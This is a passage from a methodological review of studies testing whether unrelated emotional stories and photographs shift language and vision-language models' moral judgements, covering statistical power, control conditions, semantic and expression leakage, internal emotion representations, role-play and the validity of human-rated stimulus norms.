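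With the instruction, Gemma's drop from negative stories grew from 1.7 points to 2.8. The instruction also lowered Gemma's baseline by 2.3 points, from 97.6% to 95.3%, which is more than the drop negative stories had caused without it. Experimenters testing a remedy should therefore check whether it changes the answers when there are no distractors.

Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering worked about as well as the instruction. On a smaller set of 50 scenarios, its MMAP without reasoning was 95.5% with no story, 99.4% after neutral stories and 88.0% after negative ones. With reasoning, the figures were 99.4%, 99.4% and 98.2%, and the remaining drop of 1.2 points was not significant.

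Fifty scenarios are too few to rule out a small effect. With the ten negative stories they make 500 pairs, so a drop of 1.2 points could mean that the model reversed its choice in about six. The baseline is even less certain, because a complete reversal in one scenario would change it by two points. But the drop from neutral to negative stories shrank from 11.3 points to 1.2, a large improvement for this model.

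Reasoning would be a poor remedy for distractors if it also made models ignore relevant details. Sauter and Schirmer added morally relevant context to MoralChoice dilemmas and found that turning reasoning on made only a marginal difference to models' responses. They used different models and questions from the Qwen3 reasoning test, so nobody has yet shown that reasoning can help a model resist distractors without making that same model ignore relevant details.

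### Would ten other stories have the same effect?

Each type of distractor in these tests has only ten stories or photographs, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the average. Qwen3's MMAP was on average 12.7 points lower with negative stories than with neutral ones. Every negative story might have lowered it by about that much, or two might have lowered it by about 64 points each while the other eight had no effect. In the second case, the cause would probably be something about those two stories other than their unpleasantness.

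The published *p*-values don't establish whether other distractors would have the same effects. In their mixed-effects model, Shaw and colleagues gave each scenario its own baseline but did not do the same for each distractor. The analysis therefore allows for different results with other scenarios, but treats the ten stories of each type as if they were the only ones that mattered. For Gemma's low-ambiguity scenarios, the corrected *p*-value for the difference between negative and neutral photographs is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵. This is very strong evidence that these two sets of ten photographs had different effects, but much weaker evidence that negative and neutral photographs differ in general.

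Psychologists have the same problem when they show people a few pictures meant to represent a category. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that ignoring the variation among either the people or the stimuli can seriously bias the results. They recommend a mixed-effects model with random effects for both. In a distractor test, the scenarios correspond to the people and the distractors to the stimuli. Wolsiefer explains that an analysis that ignores variation among stimuli supports conclusions about new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

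Adding more scenarios can't solve the problem. Suppose the average effects of different stories of the same type have a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error of the difference between ten negative and ten neutral stories is then:

√(*s*²/10 + *s*²/10 + variance due to the scenarios)

With enough scenarios, the last term almost disappears, but the first two stay the same. If *s* is 5 points, the standard error can't fall below 2.2 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 4.7 points, or 2.1 standard errors, because there are so few stories. Gemma's difference of 2.1 points could easily be due to the choice of stories, but the differences of 9.2 points in Llama and 12.7 in Qwen3 could not. If *s* is 15 points, the margin is about 14 points, and even Qwen3's difference would be uncertain.

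Anyone can estimate *s* by rerunning the published test and calculating the average MMAP after each story. This would also show whether one or two stories caused most of the effect.

A stronger test would use new stories. Westfall, Judd and Kenny argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that researchers who repeat an experiment should draw a new, comparable sample of stimuli, and often need a larger one. If *s* is 5 points, reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 190 stories of each type. IDEST has only 250 stories, so experimenters would have to write or collect more. About 40 stories of each type would give a margin of just over two points, enough to study effects as large as those in Llama and Qwen3.

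New photographs are harder to choose because the negative ones were already the ten lowest-rated OASIS photographs left after the exclusions, so another ten from the same database would be milder. Experimenters could look for equally unpleasant photographs in another database, such as NAPS, or take a larger sample from a wider range of valence.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 on MoralChoice questions with emotional distractors. The closest study is by Kilov and colleagues, who gave the same 30 stories to eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model read one of 1,000 short moral cases, with or without a story before it, and listed the case's morally relevant features rather than choosing an action.

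To compare the lists, the researchers used another model to turn each feature into a set of numbers. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the cosine similarities. The averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.86 between lists made with and without a negative story, and from 0.57 to 0.69 between lists about unrelated cases.

The unpleasantness of the stories made almost no difference to the models' lists of features. GPT-5.4's lists had an average similarity of 0.841 to its original lists after negative stories, 0.844 after neutral ones and 0.843 after positive ones. In all eight models, the gap between negative and neutral stories was less than 0.01. The stories changed the number of features that most models listed, but neutral stories did this in as many models as negative ones.

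This result is compatible with that of Shaw and colleagues, although Kilov and colleagues present it as more optimistic. A model can list the same considerations and still reach a different decision, much as Llama and Qwen3 changed their r/AITA verdicts while appealing to similar values. The newer test was also easier, because the models reasoned at a high setting and the prompt asked about "the following story", which separated the moral case from the distractor more clearly than the word "Later" does.

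The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much a model's lists vary when it is given the same case twice without a distractor. A score of 0.85 would mean that the stories had almost no effect if two such lists usually scored 0.86, but a noticeable effect if they usually scored 0.95. Lists for unrelated cases are not a useful baseline, because a model would have to go badly wrong to score as low as they do.

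Other evidence suggests that emotional wording may sway more capable models less. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" to descriptions of what someone did, then asked seven models to rate the action from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen3 8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The shifts in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were much smaller. These emotions belong to the person whose action the model is judging, so some may be morally relevant, as remorse often is. Still, the study suggests that results from models with three or four billion parameters may not apply to much larger ones.

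There is even less evidence about how photographs affect newer models. The only direct results for unrelated emotional photographs come from Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL 4B. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* did not test distractors, and it used older models, including Llama 3.2 90B and GPT-4o mini.

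## Is emotion the cause, or would any added image or text do the same?

Emotion may be part of the cause in some models, but nobody has ruled out the alternatives. Neutral stories account for about two-thirds of Llama's drop on clear-cut choices, so any added text may harm that model. Qwen3's choices got worse only after unpleasant stories, but those stories may also be more arousing than the neutral ones or cover different topics, or they may lead the model to predict how a person in a bad mood would behave.

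Experimenters can test each alternative by changing one property of a distractor and keeping the others the same:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Any picture | A blank or scrambled picture | It shifts answers as much as the garbage does |
| Added length | Dull text of the same length | It shifts answers as much as an unpleasant story does |
| Colour and brightness | A neutral picture with the same colours | It shifts answers as much as the garbage does |
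| Arousal | Pleasant and unpleasant items that are equally arousing | Both shift answers in the same direction |
| Topic | Equally unpleasant items on different topics | Only some topics shift answers |
| Role-play | The same story about somebody else | The shift disappears |

Shaw and colleagues included neutral and positive distractors, which help test some of these alternatives. They did not include a blank picture or a text of the same length that told no story.

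### Would any text do the same?

The IDEST stories were all written to be about the same length, so the neutral and negative stories should be similarly long. Length could explain a change in results when a neutral story is added, but it is unlikely to explain a further change when a negative story is used instead.

The Norm Bank results are useful here because the questions are so short. They average 57 characters, compared with 941 for the stories. Shaw and colleagues asked the models about 500 everyday actions and recorded the average probability of the answer "It's wrong", shown here as a percentage:

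| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.4 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.3 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9 | 16.3 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 32.8 |

Neutral stories raised the figure by 2 points in Gemma and 5 in Qwen3, and negative stories raised it by another 15 and 16, so length can't explain most of the increase. However, GPT-4.1 was harshest after neutral stories, so unpleasantness can't explain its shift.

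A direct test of length would use text that tells no story, such as washing machine instructions, cut to several lengths. If the shift grows with the length of the instructions and is as large as the shift after a story of the same length, the story's content probably doesn't matter. Experimenters should match the texts' lengths in tokens, because models process text as tokens.

### Two words of emotion

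Length is much less of a problem in the study by Saim and Jiang, who added emotion in phrases as short as "Feeling joy". They took 4,678 contested situations from r/AITA and made a positive and a negative version of each, but no neutral version with a phrase such as "On a Tuesday". Some of the change in the models' ratings could therefore come from adding any phrase.

We can estimate how much. Let *P* be the average change in a model's rating after a positive phrase and *N* the change after a negative one:

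shift shared by both phrases = (*P* + *N*)/2

shift due to valence = (*P* − *N*)/2

On the seven-point scale of moral acceptability, the results are:

| Model | *P* | *N* | Shared shift | Valence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
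| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Valence seems to explain nearly all of the shift in Qwen3 8B, but less than half of it in GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B. These estimates depend on the assumption that the positive and negative phrases were equally strong. Testing a neutral phrase as well would make that assumption unnecessary.

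Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, arranged in groups of four. In one group, someone expects their boyfriend to take them to dinner. Two versions give a good reason, such as an anniversary, and two give a bad one, such as having cheated on him. All four versions received the same emotion. Adding negative emotions led Llama 3.1 8B to rate the bad reasons above the good ones in 20% of groups, the highest rate. GPT-5.1 did so in only 3% of groups with negative emotions and 4% with positive ones. Here too, adding a neutral phrase instead would show how many reversals happen after any small change in wording.

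The emotional phrases were little tested on people. GPT-5.1 chose the emotions and wrote them into the situations. Four annotators then rated 100 situations for moral acceptability, but not for how strong the emotions seemed. Their average rating was 3.82 without emotion, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. These ratings suggest that people don't share the models' pattern, but four people are too few to be sure, and they differed. With negative emotions, one annotator's average fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85.

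### Would any picture do the same?

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran the blank-picture control that the moral distractor test lacks, though with questions about words. They asked five vision-language models to rate from 1 to 7 how easily each of 2,108 words brings an image to mind, and compared the answers with human ratings. Each word came with no picture, a white picture, random noise, or a photograph retrieved for either the same word or a different one. The picture should make no difference, because the question is about the word.

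The table shows the models' root mean square error on words that people find hard to picture. This is a typical distance from the human rating that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | No picture | White | Noise | Photo for another word | Photo for the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 1.91 | 2.67 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1.93 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 2.03 | 2.63 | 3.04 | 2.96 | 3.07 |
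| Pixtral | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 2.34 |

For LLaVA, random noise did almost as much harm as a photograph, so any picture would have had a similar effect. The content of the picture clearly mattered for Qwen2.5-VL. The white picture, the noise and the unrelated photograph made little difference to its error, but a photograph retrieved for the word raised it by 0.70 points.

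Pixtral's results show why experimenters need both a no-picture condition and a blank-picture condition. Its error was almost the same with a matching photograph as with no picture, so an experimenter who compared only these two would conclude that the photograph had no effect. But its error with the photograph was more than double its error with a blank white picture.

A picture of garbage shown before a hit-and-run is most like a mismatched photograph, one that belongs to a different word. On these words, mismatched photographs increased the error in Gemma and LLaVA but reduced it in the other three models. They did not consistently raise or lower ratings, whereas matching photographs tended to raise them, as if the models were treating the photograph as evidence that the word was easy to picture. An unrelated picture may therefore make answers less accurate without consistently raising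 or lowering them. If unpleasant photographs consistently lower the MMAP, disruption alone is a less likely explanation, although a score that starts near 100% has little room to rise.

Fifty people rated 500 of the words, each shown with either a white picture or a retrieved photograph. When the photograph was unrelated to the word, people's ratings rose by only 0.05 points on average, while the five models' ratings rose by between 0.30 and 1.65. People had rated the words in earlier studies, but nobody had rated the photographs for emotion. Three of the researchers judged how well a sample of the photographs matched their words, and agreed only moderately.

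Replacing a picture with a blank one can also show whether a model uses the picture at all. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models decided whether to accept answers to questions about images. When the image was blank, they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of model and condition. They needed the image for that task, but a distractor is irrelevant to the task, so replacing it with a blank picture should make no difference.

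### Colour and brightness

A photograph of garbage may be darker and browner than one of a meadow, and using a white picture as a control doesn't account for this difference. One solution is to shuffle the pixels of the garbage photograph, which keeps its colours and overall brightness but removes every recognisable object. However, the result looks like noise, and noise itself had effects in the study of word ratings. Another option is to change the colours of a neutral photograph to match those of the garbage, which would keep the neutral photograph's objects recognisable.

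People watching a rapid stream of pictures often miss a target that appears shortly after an emotional picture. Saunders and Chan (2025), in *Emotion-induced blindness effect from erotic images*, tested whether erotic pictures have this effect because of their content or their appearance. They used a neural network to give ordinary objects, such as a chair, the visual features of erotic photographs. When the target came two pictures after the distractor, people missed it much more often if the distractor was an erotic picture than if it was a matched object. Matching the colours of the surrounding pictures to the distractor made no difference.

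The same method could produce a picture with the colours and textures of garbage but no garbage in it. We can't predict from the human result what a model would do, since its image encoder may respond to textures that people ignore.

Experimenters could also avoid colour by using silhouettes. Kawai, Lukács and Ansorge (2021), in *A new type of pictorial database*, collected valence and arousal ratings for 583 black-and-white silhouettes from 777 people in the United States and 869 in China. Despite their simplicity, the silhouettes' average American valence ratings ranged from 1.11 to 8.35 on a nine-point scale. In a pilot study with 180 students, inverting black and white changed valence ratings little (the two versions correlated at .92) but changed arousal ratings more (.72).

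Inverting silhouettes, by swapping black and white, makes it easy to control for brightness. If 30% of a silhouette image is black, its average brightness is 70% of the maximum and the inverted version's is 30%. The two average 50%, as they would for any silhouette. Showing the model both versions and averaging its answers can therefore largely rule out overall brightness as an explanation. The set includes people and animals, which a moral distractor test would probably leave out. The experimenter would also have to check that the model recognises what the silhouettes show.

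Image generators offer a more realistic alternative. *Jury Duty* (2026) used one to make pairs of pictures with the same lighting and composition that differed in a single cultural cue. For a distractor test, a pair could show the same kitchen clean and filthy. When the researchers repeated their test with 30 pairs of real photographs, the pattern held but the effects were weaker, so generated distractors would need to be checked against photographs. They would also need human ratings.

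### The picture or a description of it?

If a photograph of garbage shifts a model's answers, the cause could be the idea of garbage or the use of an image. Replacing the photograph with a written caption would distinguish these explanations. A caption is a fairer comparison than a 941-character story because it can describe the same scene without adding a plot.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* tests the effects of added text and images separately with the Moral Dilemma Simulation, a benchmark of 84,240 computer-drawn dilemmas. Six models received each dilemma as a short text, as the model's own detailed caption of a scene, or as the scene itself. Differences in a model's answers between the short text and the caption reflect the extra detail, while differences between the caption and the scene reflect the image.

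In one of the benchmark's experiments, the researchers kept the characters the same and changed only how many people an action would save and how many would die. With text, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. Captions gave a similar pattern to text, so extra detail was not the main problem for this model.

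The researchers also varied whether the person choosing would benefit from acting. For LLaVA 1.6 34B, personal benefit multiplied the odds of acting by about 0.84 with text, 0.95 with captions and 1.58 with images (changes in log odds of −0.17, −0.05 and +0.46).

The scenes were part of the dilemma, not distractors, and each image also contained the written question, so the model had to read and reason at the same time. The researchers confirmed that models could transcribe the text accurately, but transcribing text is easier than using it to make a decision. An emotional distractor test avoids this difficulty by keeping the scenario in ordinary text.

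The scenes had no emotion ratings from people. To check that the scenes showed the intended moral themes, the researchers had Gemini write captions and looked at whether the words clustered by theme.

### Changes that push for an answer

A model may also change its answer because the added material argues for a different one. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 vision-language models on pictures and questions for which human experts had supplied the moral verdicts. The researchers then added pressure or misleading cues to the text or the picture, without changing what was right or wrong in the case. On average, the models reversed their verdict 40.3% of the time.

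This effect is much larger than most of those in the emotional distractor tests, but it is a different kind of effect because the additions suggested an answer, which a photograph of garbage doesn't do. The experts' verdicts applied to the original cases, so we can't use them to judge how persuasive or emotional people would find the additions.

The average reversal rate was about 55% for changes to the text and 19% for changes to the picture. Similarly, stories had larger effects than photographs in the moral distractor test. But the text and picture changes were of different kinds, so neither study shows that models are generally more sensitive to text. A better comparison would present the same content as text and as a picture.

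### Arousal

Arousal, rather than valence, could well explain the results, because the published stories about a quiet breakfast and a drunk man probably differ as much in excitement as in pleasantness.

Negative stories made Gemma's Norm Bank judgements more extreme in both directions. Compared with neutral stories, they raised the probability of "It's wrong" by 15 points and "It's good" by 3, and lowered that of the middle answer, "It's acceptable", by 19. This pattern also fits poorly with the idea that unpleasant stories simply make models harsher, and it might be an effect of arousal. Qwen3's pattern looks more like harshness, because "It's good" became slightly less likely.

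To separate the two causes, experimenters need four kinds of story. In this invented example, the numbers show how far each kind lowers the MMAP, in points:

| | Calm | Arousing |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0 | 6 |
| Unpleasant | 4 | 10 |

Unpleasantness adds 4 points to the drop whether the story is calm or arousing, and arousal adds 6 whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. An experimenter who compared only calm, pleasant stories with arousing, unpleasant ones would find a 10-point difference in the drop and could wrongly attribute all of it to unpleasantness.

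Experimenters should match the stories on both people's arousal ratings and the model's own, because the two often differ for pictures and may also differ for stories.

### Topic words and semantic leakage

Models often produce words related to an irrelevant detail in the prompt, even when no emotion is involved. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage. When they gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". In another completion, a man who liked koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

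The researchers wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant idea. They turned the idea and the two answers into sets of numbers to measure how similar each answer was to the idea. A prompt scored 1 if its answer was closer to the idea than the control answer was, 0 if it was further away and 0.5 if the two were equally close. Without leakage, the average score should be 50%.

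All 13 models leaked, and GPT-4o's leakage averaged between 70% and 85%, depending on the similarity measure. Llama models with instruction tuning leaked more than the same models without it. These results are for text only, but Gonen and colleagues point to a similar problem in image generators, where a request for a zebra and a street can produce a zebra crossing. They chose the ideas themselves instead of taking them from a database with human ratings, but had people judge some of the models' answers.

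In MoralChoice, the model can answer only A or B, so a word from the story can't appear in the answer. It could still make one of the actions more likely if the story and the action have similar wording. The story about the drunk man contains a lot of avoiding and looking away, which may make "ignore the victim" a more likely choice. To test this, experimenters could calculate the following for each pair of story and scenario:

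similarity of the story to the rule-breaking action − similarity of the story to the rule-following action

If the MMAP falls mainly where this difference is large, topic is a better explanation than emotion. Experimenters should also use unpleasant stories on many topics, such as a toothache, a leaking roof or a cancelled train. A shift that appears only after stories about other people would suggest that the subject matters more than the unpleasantness.

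A model might respond to an emotion word like "nauseous" without responding to the events in a story. The story about the drunk man contains both "uncomfortable" and "nauseous". *Do LLMs “Feel”?* removed emotion words from all its input texts, so that these words could not explain the differences it measured inside a model asked to express different emotions. A story about a foul smell should still be unpleasant without such words, and new human ratings could confirm this.

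Two emotions can also have the same valence but different meanings. Saim and Jiang found that remorse, a negative emotion, made models rate an action as more acceptable, while relief, a positive one, could make an action seem less acceptable. Grouping emotions into positive and negative can therefore hide what a model is responding to.

### Expression leakage

Emotional tone can carry over into what a model writes, and this may be closer to what happens in a distractor test. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this carryover expression leakage. They asked models to complete phrases such as "Her passion is", either alone or after an unrelated sentence that was positive (a compliment from a stranger), neutral (walking down a hallway) or negative (losing some keys).

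The hand-written set has 60 phrases, each with an added negative, neutral and positive sentence of similar length (averaging 9.4, 8.5 and 9.4 tokens respectively). A separate program, trained to recognise sentiment in tweets, estimated the probability that each completion was positive, neutral or negative. A negative sentence "leaked" if adding it raised the estimated probability of negative sentiment, and the researchers scored positive sentences in the same way.

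The 12 Llama and Qwen models leaked in 65% to 77% of cases. Negative sentences generally leaked more than positive ones, especially in models without instruction tuning. Shaw and colleagues cite this to support their own finding that negative distractors have the greatest effect.

The leak rate measures how often the tone shifts, regardless of the size of the shift, so a rise in the probability of negative sentiment from 5% to 6% counts the same as a rise from 5% to 90%.

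The calculation also left out the neutral sentences, which makes it harder to tell whether emotion is the cause. Suppose a model completes the bare phrase with something dull, which the program rates as 10% likely to be positive and 10% likely to be negative. Adding any sentence makes the completion livelier and raises both figures to 20%. The positive and negative sentences would then both count as leaks, even though their emotions made no difference. Comparing each completion with the one after the neutral sentence would solve this.

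Köprü and colleagues labelled the sentiment of the hand-written sentences by majority vote among themselves, so the sentences don't have norms like those in IDEST. Three annotators checked the models' completions without knowing which sentence had come first. The study included no images. As with moral distractors, telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had mixed results. It reduced the leak rate from 65% to 60% in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 67% to 71% in Qwen2.5 3B.

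If somebody in a story has just lost their keys, it is reasonable for a model to make the next sentence gloomy too. But choosing to ignore an injured stranger is a mistake, and expression leakage alone doesn't explain why a gloomier tone would lead to that choice.

### Representations of emotion inside a model

Tone might affect a model's choices through a pattern in its internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Shaw and colleagues, these representations become active in situations associated with an emotion, and some, such as those related to desperation, may drive the model towards unethical actions.

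An unpleasant story could therefore activate a representation of disgust or anger, which could affect the moral choice. Shaw and colleagues did not look inside their models, so they have no direct evidence that this happened. They also cite no evidence that photographs activate such representations.

Experimenters could test the idea by changing the representation directly. If ***h*** is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces and ***v*** is the direction in those numbers that corresponds to disgust, they can replace ***h*** with:

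***h*** + α***v***

α strengthens the representation of disgust when positive and weakens it when negative. If strengthening the representation lowers the MMAP when there is no story, the representation can cause the shift by itself. If weakening it after an unpleasant story returns the MMAP to the level measured after a neutral story, the unpleasant story probably has its effect partly through the representation.

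A test that adds an emotion direction to a model's activations needs its own control, because any large change to the activations might damage the model's answers. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how much damage to expect from a change of that size, much as a neutral story does for added text in the original test. For photographs, experimenters could start with the directions for six emotions that Xing and colleagues extracted from vision-language models.

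Even a successful test would not show whose emotion the model represents. The model might be attributing the emotion to "you", the character in the story.

### Is the model playing a person in a bad mood?

A model might shift its answers because it predicts what a person would do after the events in the story. The MoralChoice prompt encourages this by asking what "you" would do, not which action is right. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work on Claude, modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. Such a character could plausibly be in a bad mood after a bad day.

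The best evidence for role-play is Qwen3's reasoning about the user's mood after the story about the messy roommate. But this is a single published example from the test with reasoning turned on, where unpleasant stories had almost no effect on Qwen3's choices. The reasoning may not describe what the model does when it answers immediately.

Role-play could also explain the Norm Bank results. The prompt tells the model that "you" have had an unpleasant experience and are now judging someone else's conduct, and many people expect a person in a bad mood to judge harshly. The harsher verdicts are therefore not enough to tell role-play apart from a more general effect of emotion.

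Changing who the story is about would help to distinguish them. Suppose the experimenters write versions of the story and the scenario about "you" and about a woman called Anna:

| Who has the unpleasant experience? | Who makes the choice? | Shift if the model is role-playing? | Shift if any unpleasant text is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | You | Yes | Yes |
| Anna | Anna | Yes | Yes |
| Anna | You | No | Yes |
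| You | Anna | No | Yes |

The stories should be equally unpleasant in both versions, which experimenters would have to check with new ratings.

Researchers could also ask the model what most people would do after each story. If the stories that most change this prediction are also the ones that most change the model's own choice, role-play becomes a more likely explanation. Finally, they could replace "Which of the following would you do?" with "Which of the following should you do?" A bad mood may change what a person is likely to do about a hit-and-run victim without changing what they should do. If the new wording removed most of the shift in the model's choices, the original test would have measured the model's beliefs about human behaviour more than its moral judgement.

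## What else can go wrong when materials validated on people are given to models?

A model may have seen the materials during training, the experimenter may have edited them after people rated them, or the raters may have differed from the people the test is about. Even with reliable human ratings, a model's answer can depend more on the format of the question than on its content. Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix, but licence terms may prevent an experimenter from sending some pictures to a company's model.

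### Has the model seen the pictures before?

Kurdi and colleagues took 646 of the 900 OASIS photographs from Pixabay and 172 from Wikipedia. Companies train vision-language models on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web, so many models have probably seen some of these photographs with their captions. The most pleasant photograph in OASIS, a puppy in a coffee pot, is a public-domain picture on Pixabay, according to an article from the Psychonomic Society.

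A model may have seen the puppy's rating, which matters more than having seen the image. The OASIS norms are free to download, and a model that has learned them could give the puppy 6.49 out of 7 from memory. That would spoil a study that scores models on how well they predict the norms. A distractor test is less vulnerable because nobody asks the model for a rating, but models could still learn its materials. The MoralChoice scenarios and the distractors that Shaw and colleagues used are public, so a future model could learn to ignore those particular stories and still be swayed by new ones.

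Romeo and Testolin consider it "extremely unlikely" that their models were trained on the NAPS pictures, because researchers have to request the database. This is a reasonable argument for the database as a whole, but a weaker one for individual pictures. Some came from the stock of a Polish newspaper group, which may have published them elsewhere. Scientific articles reproduce a few others, including three in Romeo and Testolin's own article. If Behnke and colleagues are right that the NAPS licence waives copyright, anyone with a copy is also free to repost it. NAPS pictures are probably less common in training data than OASIS pictures, but experimenters can't assume that they are absent.

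So far, little evidence suggests that exposure explains the models' accuracy. On NAPS, valence ratings from the seven models that Nowicki and colleagues tested correlated with people's at .83 to .93. On OASIS, which is much easier to find online, the correlations for the 17 models that Ridoy and colleagues tested were similar, at .84 to .92. The comparison is rough because both the models and the pictures differed. But Nowicki and colleagues' models did best on LAI-GAI, and the team had chosen most of them by July 2025, when Behnke and colleagues were still generating some of the LAI-GAI pictures. Those pictures may simply be clearer, but the models can't have needed memorised norms to do well on them.

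Experimenters can look for signs that a model has already seen their materials. A reverse image search shows whether a photograph is online, though not whether a model was trained on it. To test for memorised norms, they could give the model only the name of each photograph and ask for its average rating to two decimal places. A model that can guess each rating to within half a point has roughly a 1% chance of being exactly right, so it should get about nine of the 900 OASIS ratings by luck. If it gets 90, it has almost certainly seen the norms. For stories, they could supply the first half and see whether the model continues word for word. A model that can't reproduce the ratings or stories may still have seen them, because models can't always reproduce what they have learned.

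A better method is to compare old materials with new ones. The experimenter takes new photographs of similar subjects, has people rate them, and matches them with the old ones on valence and arousal. Then:

effect of exposure = shift after old photographs − shift after new photographs

Suppose the old photographs lower the MMAP by 1 point and the new ones by 4. The effect of exposure is then −1 − (−4) = 3 points, which suggests that the published test underestimates how distractible the model is. The comparison needs many photographs of each kind because individual photographs may differ in their effects for other reasons.

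### Do the norms still apply after an edit?

A norm applies to the exact picture or text that people rated. Kurdi and colleagues scaled or cropped every OASIS photograph to 500 × 400 pixels, so someone who downloads a sharper original from Pixabay may get parts of the scene that the raters never saw. Cropping can also remove what made a picture unpleasant, such as an overflowing bin in the corner of a kitchen. Some models' software shrinks or divides a picture before the image encoder processes it, so experimenters should check what the encoder receives.

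An edit can change how people rate one group of pictures while leaving the overall average almost unchanged. In the LAI-GAI studies, Behnke and colleagues made female and male versions of 51 pictures, keeping the scene and the intended emotion the same, and 224 people rated them. The intended emotion averaged 4.30 out of 7 for the female versions and 4.29 for the male ones. But among the pictures meant to be amusing, the female versions averaged 4.22 and the male versions 3.79.

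Behnke and colleagues also estimated the smallest difference in feeling that people notice. They showed people pairs of pictures and asked which produced the stronger feeling. When people answered "slightly more" or "slightly less", their earlier ratings of the two pictures differed by an average of about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. An experimenter could use this as the largest acceptable change in ratings after an edit.

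Showing that a change is smaller than this takes many raters. The standard deviation of valence ratings for a typical OASIS photograph is 1.09, so with *n* people rating each version, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × 1.09 × √(2/*n*)

With 100 people per version, the margin is 0.30 points, so the edited photograph would pass only if its average were almost identical to the original's. It is usually easier to replace the old norms with new ones collected for the edited version.

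Shaw and colleagues rewrote 30 stories in the second person. "You turn your face away" might be more or less upsetting than "I turn my face away", and only new ratings can settle it. Collecting them would be cheap. Matching the English IDEST norms, with ten stories per person and 25 raters per story, would take 75 people, or £300 before fees at the £4 each that Behnke and colleagues paid. The raters should use the same scales as the original raters and see the stories in random order.

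Careless raters need to be removed. Behnke and colleagues included a picture with an instruction to choose 7 on every scale, and asked people at the end whether their answers should be used. They excluded 117 people based on these two checks.

Translated stories need new norms too, especially for arousal, which differed a lot between the IDEST languages. But new norms can't show whether the model behaves differently in another language. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models standard psychological questionnaires in several languages, found that the language affected the results, and recommends treating it as an experimental condition. All the benchmarks Shaw and colleagues used are in English, so anyone who translates the test into Polish should also translate the baseline and neutral conditions, and compare Polish answers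 only with Polish answers.

### Whose feelings do the norms describe?

Kurdi and colleagues accepted only raters in the United States, to keep cultural differences out of the norms. This makes the average ratings more precise, but they may not describe people elsewhere.

Political differences remained, and were larger for arousal than for valence. Liberals' and conservatives' average arousal ratings correlated at only .78. Conservatives found guns and police officers more arousing and more positive, while liberals found sexually explicit pictures more arousing. The raters included 396 liberals and 220 conservatives, so the norms lean towards the liberal view.

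In an invented example, liberals give a photograph of a gun an average valence of 2.4 and conservatives give it 4.2. Weighting the groups by their size in OASIS gives 3.0, while weighting them equally gives 3.3. Both averages suggest a mildly unpleasant picture, although liberals find it clearly unpleasant and conservatives find it neutral. The simplest remedy is to exclude such pictures. Shaw and colleagues excluded photographs of people, which should have removed most soldiers, police officers and nudity, but not a gun on a table, which counts as an object.

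Raters' politics seem to matter very little for most image topics. Kurdi and colleagues compared every pair of raters and found almost no correlation (−.04) between how far apart two people were politically and how well their ratings agreed. Pictures of garbage and scenery are therefore fairly safe choices.

For NAPS, Riegel and colleagues expected Iranian and European students to differ, but their average ratings were close: 4.71 and 4.87 out of 9 for valence, and 3.41 and 3.40 for arousal. The groups were too small to give precise ratings for single pictures. If the ratings varied as much as those for a typical IAPS photograph, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points. The study is reasonable evidence that the two groups responded similarly overall, but any one picture could still have a noticeably different effect in Tehran than in Warsaw.

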